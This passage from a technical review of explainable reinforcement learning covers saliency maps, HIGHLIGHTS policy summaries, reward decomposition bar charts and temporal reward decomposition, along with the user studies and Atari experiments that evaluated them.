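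Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration, including suggesting what to test, but cannot explain behaviour on their own. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, which is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who infers a strategy from a map without testing that inference.

Researchers can also support a claim about an agent by changing the game. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used no saliency maps. They measured how a critic's estimate changed as they altered the state of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If the critic had only learned to associate diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise its estimate with or without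 the pickaxe. In 95.6 per cent of the tested states, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with either alone or neither. The critic's estimate thus reflects a rule about what the agent can achieve, which a bright patch over the diamond in a saliency map could not have shown. The result doesn't show that the actor is heading for the diamond.

### Choosing which moments to show

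These experiments require a specific hypothesis and a game that researchers can edit. A viewer without either can still watch the agent play, but there are long stretches in which its choices matter little. A policy summary is a short selection of moments or clips meant to convey the agent's overall behaviour.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select these moments with the agent's own Q-values. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

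$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A driver who misses a motorway exit may lose a lot of time, while one who misses a turn in a city may be able to take the next one and lose little time. The exit is therefore the more important state. At the Ms. Pacman junction from the first section, the importance is the 13.4-point difference between going right and going left.

The algorithm picks the five most important states from 50 games the agent plays. It shows each one in a 40-step clip that includes the ten steps after the important state, and it leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap. Because the most important states may all look alike, such as five nearly identical ghost chases, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important.

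Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pacman agents of different ability. They showed people clips of two agents at a time and asked which one they would choose to play for them. In two experiments, with 40 and 48 participants, people picked the better agent more often from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random clips. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clips also led to better choices than clips from the start of play. The more varied summaries improved people's choices further.

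The importance score doesn't show why a choice matters. The gap between the actions' Q-values can be the same for a narrow escape as for a chance to eat a blue ghost. But the clip continues past the choice, so the viewer sees Ms. Pacman get away or catch the ghost.

HIGHLIGHTS remains a common point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which generates summaries in words, uses it as the baseline in a user study. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by showing clips built around states where they would choose different actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines summary clips with bars that show how much reward the agent expects from each source.

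### Adding saliency maps to the clips

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps add anything to such clips. They trained three DQN agents on Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded with the ordinary score, one only for power pills, and one with the ordinary score minus 100 each time a ghost caught it.

Huber and colleagues had to adjust the importance score for these agents. Several of the nine joystick actions do the same thing in many places, and the agents had hardly tried some of them, so the lowest Q-value could be more or less arbitrary. The adjusted score used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions instead.

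Researchers divided 133 people recruited online into four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and two saw clips picked at random from the agents' play. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps overlaid in green. The maps were made with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only the strongest contributions.

In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for objects connected with the agent's goal or the information it used, and lost points for others. In a second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf.

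| Clips shown | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made much more difference than the maps. Using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips instead of random ones clearly improved the object scores, both with and without maps. In the comparison task, the improvement was statistically significant only without maps. Adding maps to the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips changed almost nothing in either task. With random clips, the maps seemed to help people choose the better agent, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

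Results with the maps were somewhat better on the written descriptions. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for describing the three agents' strategies rose from 1.50 without maps to 2.13 with them, though this too could be chance (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pacman. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at identifying each agent's goal, but the maps did not help them tell the goals apart.

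Huber and colleagues suggest that the reason may lie with the agents rather than the viewers, since the agents may not have relied directly on the objects that determined their rewards. An agent trained only to eat power pills might choose most of its moves from the layout of the corridor around it, in which case even a perfectly accurate map would not highlight the power pills.

Some of the trouble lay with the viewers. When people with maps gave reasons for their object choices, fewer than a third of the reasons mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look at. Among the few participants with training in AI, those with maps did better in the comparison task than those without, but each group had only four or five such participants,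 so this is only weak evidence.

Huber and colleagues' own checks also showed that their saliency maps hardly depended on the action they were supposed to explain. A method such as SARFA, which isolates the reasons for one action, might have done better. The study therefore supports well-chosen clips more strongly than it counts against saliency maps in general. It also did not ask people to pick an agent's goal from a list, which Towers and colleagues did in 2025.

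### Following saliency through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues by using saliency maps in a more disciplined way. They convert the maps into numbers, compare many agents trained under controlled conditions and check the results against the agents' behaviour.

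Their basic measure is an attention profile, which gives the share of saliency that falls on each object in a list drawn up in advance, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks. "Attention" here means only this share. They compute it from the network's last hidden layer, just before its outputs:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

$R_k(x)$ is how much unit $k$ in that layer contributes to the output for screen $x$, and $R^{(k)}_o(x)$ is how much of that unit's activity comes from the pixels of object $o$. Suppose one unit accounts for 60 per cent of the output and gets half its activity from the ball, while another accounts for 40 per cent and gets a quarter from the ball. The ball's share for that screen is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The profile averages this share over 50 screens. Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 throughout training, so any change in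 the profile comes from the network, not the screens.

The first comparison covered four training algorithms on Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. But agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO.

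The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed, at times almost to zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above, which no group relied on much, had no measurable effect on any agent. 43 of the 46 claims lacked this kind of check. It confirms that some agents depended on the colour of the bricks, but it doesn't show what they were trying to do with the bricks.

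Part of the difference seems to come from DQN's replay buffer, which stores past experiences that the agent trains on repeatedly. When Beylier and colleagues enlarged the buffer, attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the change of colour, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

To study reward, they built three versions of Pong. The baseline has one ball. Distractor Pong adds a second ball that never brings reward. In Dual Pong, the agent gains a point whenever it hits the second ball and loses one whenever it misses. They trained 50 agents on each version. The Distractor agents gave most attention to the first ball, and the Dual agents to the second. The two groups' profiles hardly overlapped, with a separation score of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

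Beylier and colleagues then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. The agents went most often for the ball that had received more attention. Agents trained with the two balls' colours swapped showed the same preferences, so the preferences did not depend on colour.

Because each group had many agents and the pictures were nearly identical, this is good evidence that the training conditions changed what the networks relied on and which ball they pursued. It is slightly weaker evidence about the effect of reward alone, because the second ball also moves differently in the two versions. It bounces off the opponent's paddle in Distractor Pong but passes through it in Dual Pong.

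Part of the profile also reflects an object's size, not its importance to the agent. When the researchers made the ball larger, its share of attention was higher even before training began. The profile includes only objects that someone has thought to list, and it leaves out distances and speeds. Other saliency methods produced the same main patterns in Breakout and Pong, but the exact shares varied.

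One result was less consistent across methods. In a simulation of a human arm pressing buttons, agents gave more attention to the sight of the buttons if the buttons had moved around during training. This difference was clear with the main method (p = 0.009) but inconclusive with gradient maps.

Even an accurate profile contains little information about the future. It averages over 50 screens, so it doesn't show when the agent expects a reward. The Dual agents may prefer the second ball because it earns a reward on every hit, whereas the first earns one only when it gets past the opponent, but the profile doesn't distinguish quick rewards from distant ones. In the actor-critic agents, the profile also comes from a layer that the actor and critic share, so it mixes the agent's predictions with its choices.

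Working backwards from a profile to a reward function is harder still. The Distractor agents kept some attention on the second ball and sometimes played it, although doing so had never earned them a point. They may have confused it with the first ball, or learned to hit anything that came towards the paddle. Someone who had only the profile could easily conclude that both balls were worth points.

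## Splitting the value estimate by source of reward

Reward decomposition gives an agent a separate value estimate for each source of reward. The designer divides the reward function into named components, such as points for dots, points for power pills and a penalty for getting caught. The agent learns a Q-function for each component and chooses actions using their total. If the Distractor agents had kept a separate estimate for each ball, readers could check whether the agents predicted points from the second ball instead of guessing from an attention profile.

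If $R_c$ is the reward from component $c$, then

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_c R_c(s,a,s'), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

and the agent takes the action with the largest sum. The second equation follows from the first because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds only if every $Q_c$ describes the same policy $\pi$.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a network for this, although their aim was faster learning, not explanation. The components share the lower layers of a DQN, but each has its own output head, which gives one Q-value per action. A last layer with fixed weights adds the heads' outputs together. In one test, an agent collects fruit on a small grid where fruit can appear in ten places. With one head for each place, the network gives 40 Q-values for the four possible moves, whereas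 a DQN gives four. Each head has little to learn, since its values depend mainly on the agent's position and whether there is fruit in that one place. The agent with separate heads did clearly better than a DQN with the same network.

### Bars beside the frame

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the same numbers to explain moves. They draw a bar chart beside the frame, with one bar per component for each action. To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, they subtract one set of bars from the other:

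$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

They call the result a reward difference explanation. Each positive $\Delta_c$ is a reason for $a_1$, and each negative one is a reason against it.

At the Ms. Pacman junction from the first section, left leads to three dots and right leads to a power pill. In the version used here, getting caught also carries a penalty, and ghosts are more common on the right.

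| Component | Right | Left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0 | 27.1 | −27.1 |
| Power pills | 40.5 | 0 | +40.5 |
| Getting caught | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 34.5 | 26.1 | +8.4 |

A plain DQN outputs only the two totals. The components show that the agent gives up the dots and accepts more danger to get the power pill. This is close to the kind of contrast people ask for, according to Miller's review.

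A chart with a dozen components is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It begins with the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The method then finds the smallest set of positive reasons that add up to more than $d$. In the example, $d$ is 27.1 + 5 = 32.1, and the power pill is enough by itself. Next, the method finds the disadvantages that make all of the selected positive reasons necessary. It adds up those reasons except the smallest to get $v$, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$. With only one positive reason, $v$ is 0, so either disadvantage is enough, and the method selects the larger one, the dots. The short explanation is that the agent goes right because of the power pill, despite the dots.

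If the power pill's advantage were instead only 25 and right were the safer side by 6 points, both reasons would be needed to outweigh the 27.1 points of dots. Then $v$ would be 25, and the dots would appear in the explanation because they outweigh the power pill alone.

In the original example, the short explanation leaves out the ghosts, which don't affect the agent's choice. But a viewer who wants to know whether the agent is taking a risk needs the full chart.

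Each bar is still a discounted sum, so the chart doesn't show when the reward will come or how the agent will get it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses the timing by splitting each component again by future step. Saulières's survey also includes a method by Rietz and colleagues that combines reward decomposition with a policy divided into sub-tasks, to explain the policy as well as single actions.

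### When the components assume different policies

Van Seijen and colleagues train each head by Q-learning on its own reward, so the head's estimate moves towards

$$R_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

The maximum is a problem for explanation because it is taken separately for each head, and the best next action can differ between heads. On the square before the junction, the update for dots uses the value of going left, the update for power pills uses the value of going right, and the update for getting caught uses the value of going left, which is safer. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the three components come to 24.4, 36.5 and −0.9, a total of about 60. But Ms. Pacman can go only one way, and the better way is worth 0.9 × 34.5, or about 31.

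Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on such a total will not generally give the best policy. They also trained every head to estimate the value of moving at random. Those components do add up correctly, and they gave the best results in the fruit task, but bars drawn from them would show the rewards an agent would collect by moving at random.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, which they call drQ. It chooses the next action once, from the total, and applies that choice to every component:

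$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad \text{target for } c:\; R_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

Before the junction, $a^{+}$ is to move right, so the components become 0 for dots, 36.5 for power pills and −5.4 for getting caught. These are the rewards the agent can expect from the route it will take. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy.

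They compared the rules in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An agent trained with separate maxima stopped one square below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into the wall on its right until the episode ended. The bars showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it ends the episode, while every other move had an extra bar for gold that the agent could supposedly fetch later. It never fetched the gold, because the head for gold had learned the value of a policy that the agent as a whole did not follow. The bars correctly showed the value estimates behind the agent's move but predicted its future rewards poorly.

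In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, the agent gains 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. The designers also give smaller shaping rewards for things such as low speed and closeness to the pad, to guide learning. When the agent fired its main engine just above the ground, the bars showed that the crash penalty hardly mattered, although an observer would probably say the agent was trying not to crash. The minimal explanation contained speed and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this to be typical of the agent's decisions.

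They also noticed that some agents had large positive estimates for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. Nobody would have had a reason to suspect this error from a single total. These case studies are by the method's developers, so they show only what an expert can find with it.

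### A saliency map for each bar

Any saliency method that works on a Q-value also works on one component of it. Mapping each component separately avoids one of the losses described earlier. If hiding an object lowers the estimate for power pills by 10 and raises the estimate for dots by 10, the total doesn't change, so an ordinary map doesn't mark the object. Separate maps for the two components would both mark it, although changes within a component can still cancel out.

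In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built maps of this kind for a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank surrounded by four areas and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. The six reward components cover damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

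To make a map, the researchers change one property of an object $u$, such as turning an enemy into a friend or a big fort into a small one, and run the component's network again:

$$S_c(u) = \bigl|\,Q_c(s'_u,a) - Q_c(s,a)\,\bigr|$$

Here $s'_u$ is the altered state. Repeating this for five properties gives five maps for each bar. The absolute value removes the sign, as squaring does in earlier maps.

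With four actions and six components, the screen had 24 bars, and five maps for each bar would have made 120 maps. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that participants who had maps without bars saw one row of five maps, for the chosen action, while those who had both saw four rows, broken down by type of reward. Nobody saw the component maps without the bars, so the experiment can't show what these maps contribute by themselves.

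### Neither, maps, bars or both

The experiment had 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, a second also saw maps, a third also saw bars, and a fourth saw all three. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

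The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = .005). The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = .012). The same comparison for maps did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = .086).

People with bars were much more likely to mention that the agent maximises its score, making up 36 of the 46 who did. Part of this may come from the tutorial, which introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", a description close to one of the four ideas in the marking scheme. Maps seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, but only 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen maps, and seven or eight would be expected by chance.

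A flaw in the agent was visible in its bars. They showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend if it had another option. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. One of them thought the agent was afraid of reaching a map with only friendly forts.

The actual cause was the training method, a decomposed form of the SARSA algorithm. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, and SARSA learns the value of behaviour that includes these random acts, some of which were attacks on friends. The agent stopped exploring after training, but its estimates still included the expected losses from those attacks. Viewers could therefore see a real error in the agent's expectations by looking at the bars, but they couldn't tell what had caused it.

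Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, and at one such decision 77 per cent of participants guessed wrong. About two-thirds of those who guessed right had seen bars, which showed that destroying a fort would bring more points. At another decision, everyone who saw only bars guessed wrong, apparently because they overlooked the agent's own health. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.

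Anderson and colleagues suspect that the participants with both explanations had too much to take in. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = .007). Many tried to predict the action by working out which bars would be tallest. Participants with only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group.

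### Ranking an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports experiments with a task closer to what bars display. Participants saw several agents and judged, for pairs of reward components, which one each agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. In the Highway experiment, with 127 participants, the agents drove on a motorway and earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. The Pacman experiment, with 159 participants, used agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts.

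Some participants watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Others saw still images of the moments at the centre of those clips, with bars underneath. The groups with bars were more accurate in both experiments, however the researchers selected the moments. In Pacman the advantage was large (p < .001 in every comparison with clips alone). HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random ones only in Pacman.

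When an agent's priorities were nearly equal, the choice of moments also mattered. The table gives the share of correct answers for two such cases.

| What participants saw | Highway: speed before lane changes | Pacman: blue ghosts before normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

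With three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so no group did better than guessing in the Pacman case. A bar's height depends on how likely and how near a reward is, as well as on how much it is worth. An agent whose reward function strongly favours blue ghosts can still have a modest bar for them, because ghosts are edible only for short periods. The agent that favoured normal pills had a high bar for them because the maze was full of them, even though each pill brought it only 1 point, against at least 20 for a blue ghost.

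The reward weights therefore weren't enough to determine which answers were correct in Pacman. Septon and colleagues chose the correct answers by watching several full games and looking at the agents' Q-values, and the bars are Q-values too. This gave the groups with bars an advantage, and the researchers suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. They also trained each head using the maximum of its own Q-values, as van Seijen and colleagues did. The agents acted on the total of the bars, so the bars did determine their moves, but they may have overstated the rewards the agents would go on to collect.

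Participants' satisfaction did not track their accuracy. In Highway, all four groups gave similar ratings. In Pacman, people with bars were considerably more accurate than people with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but these groups' average ratings all lay between 5.34 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale.

### Predictors trained alongside the agent

Reward decomposition requires an agent with separate heads. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train additional networks on its experience. Each of these "influence predictors" receives rewards from one source only, such as a goal or a dangerous object, and learns from the target

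$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the system simulates both routes and averages each predictor along each one. It then turns the largest differences into a sentence, for example that going down would pass through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

In the user study, 81 participants predicted whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square. They did not know which coloured shapes were dangerous. The researchers chose the dangerous shapes after each person's first answer so that this answer was always wrong, then kept the same choice for two more rounds.

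| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% |
| Heat map of the agent's values across the grid | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Each group had about twenty people, and only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The sentences also named the dangerous objects, which participants needed to identify, whereas they had to infer them from the Q-values and heat maps. The result is good evidence that people can use a named source of reward, but weaker evidence that influence predictors are the best way to find one.

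Because the formula makes penalties positive and then takes the maximum, the influence predictor for a danger learns how quickly an agent could reach it if it tried. A predictor's output is therefore not a forecast of what the agent will meet. An agent that reliably steers around an obstacle would have a drQ bar near zero for it, but the influence predictor would still give a high value nearby. In the grid experiment, the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its weight for the agent and about 0.1 per cent for the predictor, so the explanations favour whatever is close.

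Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the agent. For each action, they subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones. The action with the highest result was the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and more often where an influence was strong. They then trained 15 predictors in Crafter for an agent searching for a diamond. In nine runs on the same map, the predictors' combined output differed from the agent's value estimate by about 3 per cent on average.

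In Crafter, the influence of each achievement, such as making a pickaxe, rose until the agent completed it and then dropped. Plotting these influences over a whole run shows the order in which the agent works towards the diamond, which a bar chart for one moment does not show. The researchers evaluated the Crafter version only with automated tests, so it is not known whether people could follow 15 influences at once.

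### Who names the components

In all of these systems, someone has to choose the components before training. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward function can be split in infinitely many ways, and the choice determines what an explanation can include. If the designers of the tank game had combined damage to friends and enemies into one component, the eight participants could not have noticed the exaggerated losses.

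Splitting the value estimate adds no information when the reward has only one source. A chess program rewarded only for winning has a single component, so its bar just repeats the Q-value. The fruit task partly avoids this problem because its several identical rewards are in different places, and a designer can give each place its own head.

Researchers have tried to find the components automatically. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for components that add up to the original reward and that an agent could collect independently of each other. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a similar idea to the distribution of possible returns, favouring components whose best actions lead to different results. Neither method names the components it finds, so a person still has to look at where each one gives reward and label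 it.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of a reward function and a short description of the system. The model returns new code that lists each component's reward separately, with a short name for each. This saves people from naming the components by hand when the code already contains distinct terms, as in Lunar Lander, but it doesn't help when the code only awards one point for a win, because there are no terms to separate.

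*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a language model to help adjust the weight of each reward component while a robot learns. Its critic has a separate branch for each component, and the training algorithm updates the actor using the sum of the adjustments calculated from the branches. Bars drawn from these branches would therefore show the critic's predictions, not the actor's choices.

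## Splitting the value estimate by time

A bar for power pills doesn't show whether the agent expects one pill in two steps or several much later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone on a small grid. If the drone goes down, it collects a 1-point coin on each of the next four steps. If it goes up, it collects nothing until it reaches a 4-point treasure chest at the end of the path. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52 now, and the chest is worth 4 × 0.8145 = 3.26.

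Both routes bring 4 points in total, and their Q-values are only 0.26 apart. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, but neither Q-value shows that. Splitting the values by source would separate the coins from the chest. But if the chest were a pile of four coins, each route would have a single bar for coins, and the bars wouldn't show which coins come sooner.

Towers and colleagues' method, temporal reward decomposition (TRD), replaces each Q-value with a list of the rewards expected at each future step. For the drone, the list for going down is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and the list for going up is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26.

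### From one number to a list

TRD depends on linearity of expectation, the same rule about averages of sums that allows a Q-value to be split by source. The rule holds even when the rewards depend on one another, as when eating a power pill makes it possible to eat a ghost. Applied to the return, it gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Bigr] = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+i}]$$

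where every average assumes that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A network cannot output infinitely many terms, so TRD outputs the first $N$ and adds all the others together in a remainder:

$$q_i = \gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+i}] \;\text{ for } i = 0,\dots,N-1, \qquad q_{\text{rest}} = \sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+i}]$$

These $N+1$ numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can still take the action with the largest total. The list can't be recovered from the total, since many lists add up to 3.52. The network therefore has to learn the list itself. For a game with nine actions and $N$ = 40, it outputs 369 numbers, whereas a DQN outputs nine.

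Training adapts Q-learning. After each step, the algorithm finds the best next action $a^{+}$ from the totals and takes the list for that action in the next state $s'$. It multiplies the list by $\gamma$ and moves it along one place, because a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from the present one. The reward that the agent has just received fills the empty place at the front, and the last two numbers merge:

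$$q_0 \to r, \qquad q_i \to \gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^{+}), \qquad q_{\text{rest}} \to \gamma\,\bigl[q_{N-1}(s',a^{+}) + q_{\text{rest}}(s',a^{+})\bigr]$$

Suppose $N$ is 3 and the drone has just made its first move down, which brings no reward. From the next square, the correct list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, with a remainder of 0.86. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. After the shift, the target is 0, 0.95, 0.90, with a remainder of 0.86 + 0.81 = 1.67.

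All the entries describe the same policy, as in drQ, because the whole list comes from one action $a^{+}$. The algorithm also corrects each entry separately. Towers and colleagues tried correcting only the total, but the entries did not settle at the right values. This is expected, because a list of 3.52 followed by four zeros has the same total as the correct list.

A longer forecast requires more outputs, unless each entry covers several steps. With two entries of two steps each, the list for going down becomes 0.95 and 1.76, with a remainder of 0.81. The list for going up becomes 0 and 0, with a remainder of 3.26. If each entry covers $w$ steps, the same number of outputs reaches $w$ times as far ahead, but the viewer can no longer tell at which of those steps the reward is expected.

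### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues started with published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. They used QDagger, in which a new agent, the student, learns from an existing one, the teacher. The student trains first on a million steps of the teacher's stored experience and then on four million steps of its own play. An extra term in the training error pulls the student's choices towards the teacher's.

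With $N$ = 25, the students scored slightly higher than their teachers in one training run.

| Game | Teacher (DQN) | Student (TRD) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran at 248 steps a second, about 10 per cent slower than an ordinary DQN at 274. Part of the slowdown comes from running the teacher alongside the student.

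The researchers expected longer lists to need more training, but found no such effect for any $N$ from 5 to 25. They therefore used $N$ = 40, beyond the range they had compared, for the agents whose forecasts they displayed. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the method, suggests that training first on the teacher's experience kept the many linked outputs from drifting apart. If so, TRD may be harder to train where no good teacher exists.

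### Forecasts, maps and comparisons

The simplest display plots the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, with the discount factor divided out. For one Space Invaders frame, the plot has clear peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead. A third reward falls about 23 or 24 steps ahead, and a fourth spreads over steps 30 to 40. For a Breakout frame, the peaks are about 15 steps apart. In Ms. Pacman, they come about every three steps and stay sharp until about 25 steps ahead. In videos of whole games, the peaks move towards the present like waves.

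The spacing fits the games, since the player can only shoot aliens or break bricks at intervals. But readers need to know the game to make that connection, because the plot doesn't show that the reward six steps ahead is for shooting an alien, or which alien. Towers found that users struggled to interpret such graphs. When the forecasts were put into words, people did only moderately better than guessing at naming an agent's goal.

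The second display is a saliency map for the reward expected at a particular future step. Grad-CAM can produce a map for each step because the network outputs each expected reward separately. Towers and colleagues compared two of these maps for a frame of Breakout. The map for the reward one step ahead highlights the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead highlights the bricks more than the ball. This makes sense because the ball will have moved by then, but the arrangement of the bricks will still affect what it can hit.

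A single map of the Q-value would mix these effects. It could also miss a feature that raises one expected reward and lowers another by the same amount, such as the doorway described earlier. With a map for each step, the doorway can appear in the maps for both rewards. But the map for step 40 shows only which bricks in the current frame affect the forecast, not where the ball will be or which brick it will hit.

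Towers and colleagues showed these maps on examples but did not test them by changing the game. One example, a frame from the end of a game, goes against the pattern: the ball is important for the reward 40 steps ahead but unimportant for the reward one step ahead. The researchers say the reason is unclear. Someone could test the interpretation with Atrey and colleagues' approach, by moving the ball or removing bricks and checking which entries in the list change. If the bricks matter more for distant rewards, removing some should change the entry for step 40 more than the entry for step 1.

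The third display subtracts the list for one action from the list for another. In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brings a reward, and doing nothing brings a similar one slightly later, so the difference spikes once in each direction and then returns to zero. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. In River Raid, where the player flies a plane up a river, one expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right, and the two forecasts then slowly converge.

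Forecasts like these tend to converge because the comparison changes only one action. The agent then goes back to its usual policy and can often make up for the change. Changing one step therefore won't reveal much about why the Seaquest agent is shooting instead of going up for air. *TalkToAgent* allows the alternative action to continue over a chosen interval, but it needs a simulator to work out what would follow.

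### Forecasting events

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Franco Ruggeri and colleagues forecast other things besides reward. Their method, temporal policy decomposition (TPD), leaves the agent as it is and trains separate predictors, which they call explainers. An explainer predicts an expected future outcome:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\bigr]$$

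The function $o$ measures whatever the user wants to know about a single step, and $h$ is the number of steps ahead. If $o$ is the reward, TPD gives the same kind of forecast as TRD. If $o$ is 1 when a particular event happens and 0 when it doesn't, $O_h$ is the probability of that event $h$ steps ahead.

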